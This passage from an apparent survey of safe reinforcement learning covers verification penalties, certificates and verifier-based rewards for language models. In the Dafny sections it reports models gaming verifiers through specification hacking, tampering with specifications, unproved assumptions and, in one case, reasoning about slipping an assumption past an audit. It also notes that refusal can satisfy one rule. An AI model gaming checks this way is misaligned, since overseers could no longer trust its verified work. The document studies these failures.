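Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used the violation rate as a penalty in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*. They trained a small wheeled robot to reach targets using 11 laser distance readings and the target's direction and distance. One property was "if an obstacle is close in front, do not go forward", and two others covered left and right turns. Whenever the robot came close to an obstacle, the program subtracted the violation rate of the relevant properties from the reward. If the network would drive forward for 76 percent of the inputs in the region, the penalty was 0.76, even if the robot had not hit anything.

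An exact tool published by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli in 2021 needed about 157 seconds to compute the rate. This is far too slow to run at every training step, so the program estimated the rate from random inputs instead. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate took 0.06 seconds and averaged 76.2 percent, compared with the exact 76.5 percent.

After training, the researchers applied the exact tool to the final networks. The new penalty lowered the sum of the violation rates for the three properties by 8 percent with fixed obstacles and by 30 percent with moving ones, compared with an ordinary collision penalty. Results varied widely across the ten training runs, so the 8 percent reduction could be due to chance. In an unfamiliar arena, robots trained with the new penalty reached more targets than those trained with the ordinary one (7.7 against 6.4) and had a lower collision cost (17.9 against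 25.5). Robots trained with no penalty reached 10.0 targets, with a collision cost of 52.

The form of the penalty may explain why the improvement was modest. The penalty depends on what the network would do near the current state, and it is the same whichever action the robot takes there. The robot therefore learns to avoid states with a high penalty more directly than it learns to choose better actions in them. The violation rate also weights every combination of laser readings in the region equally, including ones that no real room would produce.

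### Restarting from the failures

The policy can also practise near the states where it failed. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) define a small box around the state just before each violation in training. Some later episodes start inside these boxes, and the share of such episodes falls as training goes on.

Across 50 training runs per method, the effect of the restarts depended on the task. For a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit, they cut the share of training steps in which PPO with a multiplier exceeded its cost limit from 57 to 4 percent. In a power-grid task, they raised that share from 44 to 59 percent. In the two speed-limit tasks, the multiplier methods ended training with higher returns without the restarts, although all versions met the limit by then.

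In this method, the failures come from ordinary training, and the verifier only measures the result. For the navigation task, the researchers computed violation rates in three of the boxes. Restarts lowered the rate in 10 of 12 comparisons, for example from 0.59 to 0.22 percent for PPO in the third box. With TRPO, the rate in that box rose from 0.8 to 1 percent. The boxes came from the training of the restart versions, so the comparison favours those versions, which had trained in similar places.

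König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, close the loop by restarting from failures that the verifier finds. Their policy is a decision tree, which divides the states into boxes and assigns one action to each, so it is easier to verify than a neural network. The loop has five steps:

1. **Train.** PPO trains the tree on the ordinary task.
2. **Verify.** The program takes the set of all starting states, cuts it along the tree's divisions, and computes where each piece goes next. It repeats this for up to 200 steps.
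3. **Extract.** If a piece leaves the safe region, the program traces it back, by ten steps in the Cartpole task. Starting at the violation itself would be useless, because it has already happened.
4. **Retrain.** Half of the new episodes start in the regions found this way, and half start as usual.
5. **Verify again.** In Cartpole, the new tree replaces the old one only if the program can verify it for at least as many steps.

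In Cartpole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Without counterexamples, the same loop needed ten rounds to match the full loop's progress in two. The proofs still covered less than half of the 200-step episode on average. Verification ran out of memory in some runs, and an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, so the trees may be safe for longer than the proofs show.

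The second task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 runs, the loop turned a tree that failed verification into one that provably succeeds from every starting position.

The study also shows that a high return does not mean a policy can be verified as safe. Although the ordinary Cartpole reward covers the safety condition completely, the program could not verify that any tree with near-maximal return was safe for 200 steps, and it verified one for only 27 steps.

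### Training on the bounds themselves

A restart gives the policy more experience near a failure, but the learner still has to discover the right action by trial and error. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) instead calculate how each network parameter affects the verifier's bounds and adjust the parameters accordingly.

Suppose an obstacle occupies the positions from 4 to 6 m, and the verifier finds that the vehicle will be between 3 and 4.5 m after ten steps. The loss multiplies the two overlaps, (4.5 − 4) × (6 − 3) = 1.5. If training lowers the upper bound to 4.2 m, the loss falls to 0.6, and at 4 m it reaches zero. The program starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually. It also keeps training on regions that came close to a violation at earlier steps, because the policy could otherwise become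 unsafe there. If one network cannot cover all starting states, the program trains several and picks one based on the starting state.

The researchers compared their method with five others that train for safety without using a verifier's bounds. The table gives the number of steps for which every starting state is provably safe, and the average reward. The "best other" figures can come from different methods.

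| Task | State variables | Steps verified | Best other | Reward | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Lane following is the only task with a large loss of reward. In that task, the other policies stayed safe in at least 99.9 percent of sampled runs, but the verifier could prove them safe for no more than eight steps. Its bounds for those policies may have been too loose to prove more. Part of the gain in the table is therefore probably due to the new networks being easier to verify, in addition to any gain in safety. The new policies had no violations in sampled 500-step episodes, but the proof for the three-dimensional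 drone covers only 15 steps. All the proofs apply to a neural network that approximates the physics.

### A second network as proof

A proof without a time limit needs a condition that carries over from each step to the next. A learned certificate provides one. It is a second network $V$ that gives every state a number, much as a control barrier function does. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, require three things of it, where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ under the policy, $\alpha>\beta$ and $\epsilon>0$:

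- $V(x)\le\beta$ in every starting state.
- $V(x)-V(x')\ge\epsilon$ in every state outside the goal where $V(x)\le\beta$.
- $V(x)\ge\alpha$ in every unsafe state.

Along a run, the value starts at or below $\beta$ and decreases at every step, so the run cannot reach an unsafe state, where the value is at least $\alpha$. The value also has a lower bound, so it cannot decrease forever, and the run must reach the goal. The proof does not cover what happens after the run reaches the goal. Each condition involves at most one step, so the verifier never has to follow a long run.

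The first two conditions become loss terms, which the program averages over sampled states:

$$\ell_{\text{start}}=\max\big(0,\;V(x)-\beta+\delta_1\big),\qquad \ell_{\text{step}}=10\max\big(0,\;V(x')-V(x)+\epsilon+\delta_2\big).$$

The small numbers $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ make the terms slightly stricter than the conditions. If the value rises from 0.90 to 0.95 in one step, that state contributes about 0.5 to the second term. Training can reduce this contribution by changing the certificate's values or the policy's action. The third condition could have a similar term, but Mandal and colleagues instead fix $V$ at 1.2 in unsafe states and at −10 in the goal.

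A loss of zero means only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. A verifier called Marabou then checks all the states in between. If it finds a counterexample, the program adds nearby points to the training data and retrains both networks.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The system has four state variables, the policy has two layers of 20 units, and the certificate has two layers of 30. Without the fixed values, only one of 25 attempts produced a proof within 12 hours. With them, the method worked for starting positions up to 3 m from the target along each axis, but not for 4 m. The researchers then built a chain of certificates, each showing that the spacecraft reaches the region covered by an earlier one. Five links extended the proof to 11 m and took about 5.7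 hours. For the same docking problem, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that following the reachable states step by step gave no guarantee.

Proofs of this kind still cover only small systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) verified certificates for random processes with three to five variables, where an earlier method had found none. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) handles platoons of vehicles and teams of robots by giving each member a certificate that depends only on its neighbours, and reuses certificates between systems with the same structure. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, so a loss of zero is a proof and no separate verifier is needed. Its computing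 time grows polynomially, which allows proofs for systems with more variables.

A certificate can also support a safety filter. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes a certificate trained for a small racing car's simple backup controller. The training program looks for whole regions where the certificate is wrong, because a search for single counterexamples can miss failures elsewhere. Searching for regions reduced the time to a proof in all the paper's benchmarks. On the track, the filter let another controller drive and switched to the backup whenever the next state would have left the certified region. The car broke no safety constraint on a real circuit that was new to it. The proof assumes that a neural network model of the car under the backup controller matches the real car exactly.

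## Checkable rules as rewards for language models

Networks with a few dozen units are already hard to verify, and a language model has billions of parameters, so researchers check the model's outputs instead. Each proof covers a single output, such as a program or a plan, and holds regardless of which model produced it. The checker can also be used after training to reject bad outputs before anyone uses them.

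When a language model is the policy, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete answer. If the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools such as a search engine or a database, each call is also an action. A monitor can check the sequence of calls much as it would check a vehicle's positions. "Never recommend a drug before checking for interactions" is a formal rule about such a sequence, but no program can decide exactly which answers break the rule "Never help anyone cause harm." Many safety requirements for language models have this problem, so designers often have to train on a learned estimate of harm instead of an exact check.

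Most of the studies below train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method. For each prompt, the program samples several answers, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. For a pass-or-fail reward, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both passing and failing answers as $1-p^K-(1-p)^K$, where $K$ is the number of answers and $p$ is the chance that each one passes. With eight answers, this is 94 percent for $p=0.3$ but only 8 percent for $p=0.01$.

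### Rewards from program verifiers

A program verifier tries to prove that a program satisfies its specification, a formal statement of what it must guarantee, for every permitted input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a function that looks for a number $x$ in an array and returns a position $i$. Its specification has three conditions:

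- $i$ is between 0 and the length of the array.
- The array holds $x$ at position $i$, unless $i$ equals the length.
- No earlier position holds $x$.

The example is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny also checks standard safety conditions, such as never reading outside an array. It often needs proof annotations from the programmer, such as loop invariants, which are statements that remain true on every pass through a loop.

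The verdict is exact only for the conditions as written. If the specification contained only the first condition, a function that always returned 0 would pass.

Systems that prove mathematical theorems learn from verdicts of the same kind. DeepSeek-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, trained on the output of Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Tan tested whether the approach carries over to software, using a model with 7 billion parameters and programming exercises with Dafny specifications. There were 618 exercises for training and 265 for testing. The reward was

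$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the program compiles and verifies,}\\ 0.1 & \text{if it compiles but does not verify,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A separate check set the reward to 0 if the model had altered the specification or used a command that turns off verification. During training, the average reward on the test exercises rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Partial credit can account for only a small part of that peak, so the model must have produced verified programs for at least 53 percent of the exercises.

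### Specification hacking

Tan then read some of the programs and found that the model had often not solved the exercise. One exercise, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a specification that required only a result of at least 0. The model wrote a single line:

`result := 0;`

Another exercise asked for the area of a farm that remains after part of it is taken up. The specification defined a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that calculated the answer, and required the result to equal its value. The model called the function:

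`result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);`

The verifier was right to accept both programs, because they satisfy their specifications. Tan calls this behaviour specification hacking. A "verified" program satisfies the specification it was given, which may not be what the specification's writer intended. The first specification was too weak, and the second revealed the answer. The partial reward had a similar effect, because it encouraged the model to settle on short templates that compiled even when they proved nothing.

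It is unclear how often this happened. Tan inspected the five test exercises for which the program had logged outputs throughout training. These show how the model earned its reward, but five exercises are too few to estimate a rate. The thesis defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that alter the specification or bypass the verifier. The two programs above would not count towards it, since both left the specification unchanged.

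The filtering step gives a rough idea of how common flawed exercises were. Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description in words, and for how much of the solution it revealed. Only 1,149 passed. Among tasks from the source used in the first experiment, 196 of 677 did. Some tasks were rejected only for being too easy, so the rejection rates overstate the share with faulty specifications.

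| Training | Measure on test tasks | Before | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 7B model, one attempt | Average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks, 7B model, one attempt | Average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, 30B model, up to four attempts | Share verified | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.311 |

On the filtered tasks, the 7B model earned much less reward and lost most of its gains before training ended. With fewer easy ways to earn reward, more groups of answers failed completely, which gave the model nothing to learn from. The drop does not measure how much of the original reward came from hacking, because the filtered tasks also came from other sources and required a different output format. The filter also let through specifications that revealed a little of the solution.

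In the third experiment, the model saw the verifier's error messages and could try again, with a reward of $0.75^{t-1}$ for success on attempt $t$. The thesis's abstract compares the final result of 31.1 percent with 9.7 percent in the second experiment, but the third experiment also used a model more than four times as large. The extra attempts contributed little. In a sample of 320 logged test episodes, 90 ended in a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. After a failure, the model often submitted an empty or nearly empty program instead of repairing the proof.

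### Partial credit and an audit

Ma and colleagues address both the lack of signal and the temptation to change the specification. A verifier splits its task into proof obligations, such as each condition on the result or each array access, and reports which ones it could not prove. Their program sorts these obligations into categories and calculates

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c},$$

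where $r_c$ is the proved share of category $c$ and $w_c$ is the weight of that category. Suppose a task has three conditions on the result, with a category weight of 1, and one requirement that the program terminates, with a weight of 0.25. A program that meets two of the three conditions and terminates gets $(2/3+0.25)/1.25=0.73$. A pass-or-fail reward would give it 0. The program counts the obligations before the episode starts, so the model cannot raise its score by adding trivial ones of its own.

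An audit then compares the submitted specification with the original and checks for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. The penalty is 1 point for altering the specification and 3 points for an unproved assumption. A program that verifies and passes the audit gets 2 extra points.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, with the original specification | 0 to 1 |
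| Verified, with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or less |

The model can run the verifier and revise its program over 20 turns. A 35-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote verified programs for 93.5 percent of the test tasks in DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, up from 66.1 percent before training. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical training, the model reached 71.0 percent. When the model was given the code and had to add only the annotations, the two rewards led to similar scores (76.7 and 75.2 percent). The researchers chose the best version from each training run by its score on the same test tasks, so all the scores after training are somewhat too high.

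At the start of training, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the share fell to almost zero. The audit ran throughout training and testing, so the drop does not show that the model would leave specifications alone without it.

The large penalties interfered with one training method, which uses a second network to estimate returns. When Ma and colleagues used this method in place of GRPO, the second network learned to predict the penalties better than the partial credit. Reward rose during training, but the share of verified test programs fell.

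The search for forbidden commands works only if the list of them is complete. In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model inserted an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported every obligation as proved, but the audit penalized the submission. In its written reasoning on the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. More generally, penalizing behavior that a monitor detects can teach a model to hide that behavior.

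The audit would also accept both of the programs that Tan found, because it protects the original specification whether that specification is good or bad. A further experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that a proof can miss errors even when the specification is detailed. The model had to fix a reported problem in a real Python project and also write a separate, verified program that captured the required behaviour. In the last round, it produced a verified program for 95 of 109 problems, but its fix passed the project's own tests for only 79, so at least 16 problems had a valid proof and a fix that failed the tests.

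In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes letting language models draft specifications and models of their environment, with a verifier's feedback as a training reward. This would need some protection against specifications that are easy to satisfy, since the language model would write both the specification and whatever is checked against it.

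### Plans checked against formal constraints

A robot's plan is shorter and simpler than a program. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects. Its third version adds constraints on the whole sequence of states. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example that no block may ever stand on a fragile one. They trained language models on plans that satisfy such constraints, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with rewards based on a checker's verdicts.

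In a follow-up, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, applied this to models small enough to run on a robot. Their checker first tests whether it can parse the plan, then whether every action's preconditions hold, whether the plan keeps to the safety constraints, and whether it reaches the goal. The first failure determines the range of the reward:

| First failure | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
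| Precondition | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Safety constraint | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Goal not reached | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| None | 1 |

Within a range, the reward depends on progress. If the shortest plan from the start has $d_0$ steps and the shortest plan from the point of failure has $d_1$, progress is

$$\phi=\frac{d_0-d_1}{d_0+d_1},$$

and the reward for a range from $\ell$ to $h$ is $\ell+(h-\ell)(\phi+1)/2$. For example, a plan that breaks a safety constraint when 4 of 10 steps remain has $\phi=0.43$ and a reward of −0.46. The ranges do not overlap, so an unsafe plan always scores below a safe one that stops short of the goal.

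The table gives results for 200 test prompts, as percentages.

| Model | Training | Success | Precondition failures | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 59.0 | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 70.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 62.0 | 30.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-8B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 74.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Imitation | 67.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
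| Qwen3-14B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 76.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |

Reinforcement learning mainly taught the models to write plans that can be carried out. Safety violations were already at most 1 percent, or two plans in 200, so the safety part of the reward could improve very little. The checker also stops at the first failure, so it never assessed the safety of the 18 to 25 percent of plans that still failed a precondition.

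Most of the improvement in safety came from the choice of examples to imitate. The researchers kept a constraint only if it ruled out the plan an ordinary planner had found but left another plan possible. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on plans without constraints broke the constraints in 80 percent of the plans that reached the goal. After training on the selected examples, the figure was 0.8 percent. This selection also partly guards against empty specifications, because it discards any constraint that the usual plan already satisfies.

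The constraints still have to be right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the correct meaning. Even a correct plan can fail in the physical world. When Xu and colleagues tried the trained 4-billion-parameter model on a robot arm, the checker accepted 19 of 30 plans, and the arm failed to complete 5 of those 19 because it misplaced a block or could not reach far enough.

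A checker's verdicts can also improve a planner without changing its network. *LAD-VF* (2025) translates each plan into an automaton and runs a model checker on it. It then uses the share of violated specifications, such as 0.2 when 3 out of 15 are violated, to guide changes to the prompt.

### Rules for an agent's tool calls

Most work of this kind on tool-using agents blocks bad calls instead of training the model to avoid them. *MENTOR* (2026), for example, builds a shield from temporal logic rules, and the shield also specifies which call the agent must make first. Dantas and colleagues call such run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. But they cite a study in which, despite blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. An agent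 that had learned the rules might need fewer corrections.

Examples of such training appear to be few. In one, Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in an extended temporal logic, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation", and give each rule $i$ a weight $w_i$. The agent's compliance is

$$C=1-\frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

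Half of the training reward depends on compliance with the rules, a quarter on the correctness of the final answer, and a quarter on similarity to a reference sequence of tool calls. The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 300 short tasks with artificial tools that do arithmetic. The rules specify, for example, which tool to call for even numbers and in what order to call the tools.

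| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures not in training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7 | 46.2 |
| Trained procedures, new tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1 | 61.5 |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4 | 57.2 |

The gains extend to procedures and tool names that were new to the model, so it learned more than particular sequences of calls. It is uncertain how much of the gain is due to the rules, because the reward also included the correct answer and the reference sequence. The experiment used a single small model.

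A compliance of 0.8 also means the model was still breaking rules. The score lets a model make up for breaking one rule by following others, whereas a safety condition allows no exceptions. In one task, the weights add up to 46.5, so breaking a rule with a weight of 1 would lower compliance by 0.02 and the reward by 0.01, which a better final answer could easily offset. For a call that must never happen, such as deleting a patient's records, the designer would need a far larger weight or a separate penalty.

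Elkoussy and Perez also found a rule that an agent can satisfy by refusing to answer. It requires every name and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool, which should prevent the model from making things up. A refusal passes because it contains no names or numbers. The researchers did not train on this rule, but they tested three models with a prompt that told them to refuse unless they could answer from retrieved evidence. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6 to 13.1 percent, but only 3.4 percent of all answers both satisfied it and were correct. Most of the other answers that satisfied it were refusals. Used as the only reward, the rule would favour a model that always refuses.

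### Learned estimates of harm

Where nobody can write a rule, designers train a second network on human judgements and use its output as the signal. A well-known early example is Safe RLHF, published by Dai and colleagues in 2023. Human raters judged answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model $R$, which estimates how helpful an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, and a cost model $C$, which is positive for answers it classifies as harmful and negative for the rest. They then trained the language model to solve

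$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le -d,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is, and a multiplier adjusts the weight on the cost during training. After three rounds, human raters found the model more helpful and less harmful than Alpaca-7B, the model it started from.

This limit is looser than a cap on violations, because harmless answers have negative costs that can offset harmful ones. If 95 of 100 answers have a cost of −1 and the other 5 have a cost of 15, the average is −0.2, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though those 5 answers are seriously harmful.

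The cost model can also misjudge any particular answer. Ma and colleagues point out that a learned reward model only approximates correctness, and that training against it drifts towards outputs that score well without being correct. The same applies to a learned cost. A verifier's written specification may differ from the intended one, but a person can read it to look for the difference. A cost model has no written specification to inspect, and its errors are spread across a network's parameters.

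Some methods use a learned estimate even for rules that people can state. *RepV* (2025) estimates the probability that a robot's plan complies with a rule written in ordinary language. It then trains the planner either to imitate plans that are rated very likely to comply, or to prefer whichever of two plans for the same task has the higher probability. In both cases, a plan that breaks the rule but gets a high estimate becomes an example for the planner to follow.

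## Whether policies keep to the condition in new situations

As in the bridge example, a policy that has stopped breaking its safety condition in training may track the condition itself, or it may only avoid the states and cues that came with penalties. Suppose that every lower speed limit in training was 10 m/s and began at a sign 60 m after a bend, and that the vehicle left every bend at 20 m/s. A policy that tracks the limit and brakes 50 m before the sign would brake at the same place as one that uses the bend as its cue and brakes 10 m after it.

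The braking formula shows where they differ:

| Change | Policy that tracks the limit | Policy that brakes after bends |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on a straight road | Passes the sign at 10 m/s | Passes the sign at 20 m/s |
| Bend with no lower limit after it | Holds 20 m/s | Slows down for no reason |
| Limit of 8 m/s after a bend | Brakes at 56 m, passes at 8 m/s | Brakes at 50 m, passes at 10 m/s |
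| Distance reading 5 m too high | Brakes at 45 m, passes at 11.4 m/s | Brakes at 50 m, passes at 10 m/s |
| Brakes weakened to 2 m/s² | Passes at 14.1 m/s | Passes at 14.1 m/s |

The bend without a lower limit is a convenient test because the policy that follows bends will be too cautious there, which reveals the error without risking a violation. The 8 m/s test works only if the policy receives the posted limit as an input. Weaker brakes make both policies fail equally, and a faulty distance reading even favours the one that follows bends. A sensor test can distinguish the two only if the experimenter disturbs the input that should be irrelevant, here the view of the bend.

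Further training without the penalty can also separate the two policies, but only on roads that have bends and no lower limits. On these roads, the policy that tracks the limit already drives at full speed, so it can't earn more reward by changing. The other policy earns more once it stops braking after bends, and it will then break the limit when lower limits return. If the training roads include lower limits, both policies eventually learn to speed because speeding earns more reward.

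### New layouts

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes an early test of this kind, called the lava world. The learner trains on a single grid, where it must reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava, and is then tested on a grid where the lake's edges have moved up or down. Because it has seen only one grid, it cannot tell whether the penalty comes from the lava or from those particular squares.

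Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained deep Q-learning agents on up to 1,000 five-by-five grids and tested them on new grids of the same kind. Each grid had one lava square (−1 point) and one goal (+1 point) in varying positions. Agents that performed perfectly in training could still walk into lava on new grids, even after training on 1,000 grids. The rule they had to learn was very simple, and the lava was always visible from the neighbouring square.

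Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced catastrophes. All nine fitted the training grids, but they made different mistakes elsewhere, so averaging often cancelled out a fatal mistake. In CoinRun, a platform game where the player has to jump over lava, averaging five policies made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the player commits to a bad jump several steps before landing. They also cite work on similar grids in which learners generalized perfectly after training on 10,000 environments, so enough variety in training may solve the problem in small environments.

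Policies can also become unsafe in more crowded scenes. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained teams of three agents among three obstacles, or six in three dimensions, and then added agents and obstacles to a map of the same size. As the number of agents grew, all the comparison methods failed to stay safe. The paper's own method stayed safe, but it has constraint control built in, so the result does not show that a learned policy can stay safe on its own.

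Failures like these may occur because the policy lacks the skills for an unfamiliar environment. A policy can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them for something other than the intended goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that did this in slightly modified versions of Procgen games, even though they had trained on Procgen's randomly generated levels, which are meant to produce robust behaviour.

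One of these agents was trained to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined what the agent did when the cheese could be anywhere. In some mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it went to the top-right corner instead. It had learned to pursue both the cheese, which was the intended goal, and the corner, which was only a cue. A vehicle could likewise learn to respond partly to signs and partly to bends. The maze experiments support this only by analogy, because the agent was trained to reach something rather than avoid it.

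More varied training helped in the 2021 experiments, but unusual cases need enough weight in training. Suppose one training road in 1,000 has a lower limit on a straight stretch, and a policy loses 50 points for a violation. A policy that responds to bends rather than the limit then loses only 0.05 points per road on average, which can easily be too little to change what it learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training based on regret, the gap between the best possible return in an environment and the return the policy gets there. The policy's regret on the unusual road is close to 50, so a program that selects roads with high regret would keep choosing that one. In the paper's grid worlds, ordinary randomization led to goal misgeneralization. Current regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy with the smallest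 worst-case regret.

### Changed physics

In medicine, patients who must meet the same safety condition can respond differently to treatment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, whose blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They trained each policy on one patient and then tested it on nine others in the same simulator. The patients differed in traits such as insulin sensitivity, which the policy could not observe.

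Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83 to 89 percent of the time in the training patients, but 74 to 78 percent of the time in new patients. The eighth never learned the task and stayed below 40 percent in both groups. Test episodes lasted seven days and training episodes lasted one, so accumulated errors may have contributed to the drop.

This gap does not show that the policies had learned the wrong cue, because a policy that tracked the glucose range perfectly for one patient could still give another too much insulin, just as the vehicle with weakened brakes passes the sign too fast under any policy. Safer actions were available, however, since a shield that fitted a glucose model to each patient's recent data raised the time in range for PPO with a multiplier. The increase was 14 percentage points in type 2 patients with a pump, 8 in type 1 patients and 4 in type 2 patients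 without a pump.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for changes of this sort. If a policy enters an unsafe state with probability $\alpha$ before a change of size $\delta$, the probability afterwards is at most

$$\alpha+L\delta,$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the violation risk depends on the quantity that changed. With $\alpha=0.01$, $L=0.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the bound is 11 percent. This suits gradual changes such as brake wear, if an engineer can estimate $L$. It gives no reassurance about a large change, and it does not depend on whether the policy follows signs or bends.

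### Disturbed sensors

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, argue that constrained training makes policies fragile. They call a problem tempting if some policy that exceeds the budget earns more reward than the best policy within it. They prove that in a tempting problem, the best policy within the budget uses all of it.

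In the failing-brakes example, always driving slowly would leave part of the budget unused. Mixing in fast runs until the budget is used up raises the average return from 50 to 72.

When the budget is close to zero, the best policy drives just below the speed limit after passing the sign, say at 9.9 m/s. If the speedometer then reads 0.2 m/s too low, the vehicle settles at 10.1 m/s and breaks the limit at every step. The policy tracks the condition precisely, but it fails because its margin is smaller than the speedometer's error.

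Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots ("ants") with PPO and a PID-controlled multiplier. In the "run" tasks, the robots had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the "circle" tasks, they earned reward for following a circle that extended beyond the safe region. The researchers then kept the networks fixed and altered every observation slightly. One attack chose the alteration that would most raise the cost, and another the alteration that would most raise the task reward. The table shows average costs per episode under the second attack.

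| Task | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, attacked | Policy trained under attack, attacked | Return given up without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Drone, run | 0.0 | 78.8 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 3.0 | 34% |

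In the car's run task, the attack also raised the return from 561 to 625, so an operator watching only the return would have seen an improvement. Training on random noise instead of attacks left the car's cost at 184.

The researchers computed these worst-case disturbances from the policy and its value estimates. Ordinary sensor errors are less harmful. Even a milder deliberate attack, designed to change the car's actions as much as possible in risky states, raised its cost only to 3.7. The experiment therefore measures how far a policy stays from the limit and how steeply its actions change with its inputs. It can't distinguish a policy that tracks the limit from one that follows cues.

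Liu and colleagues also bound the extra cost from a single disturbed observation by

$$2L\epsilon\left(p\,C+\frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

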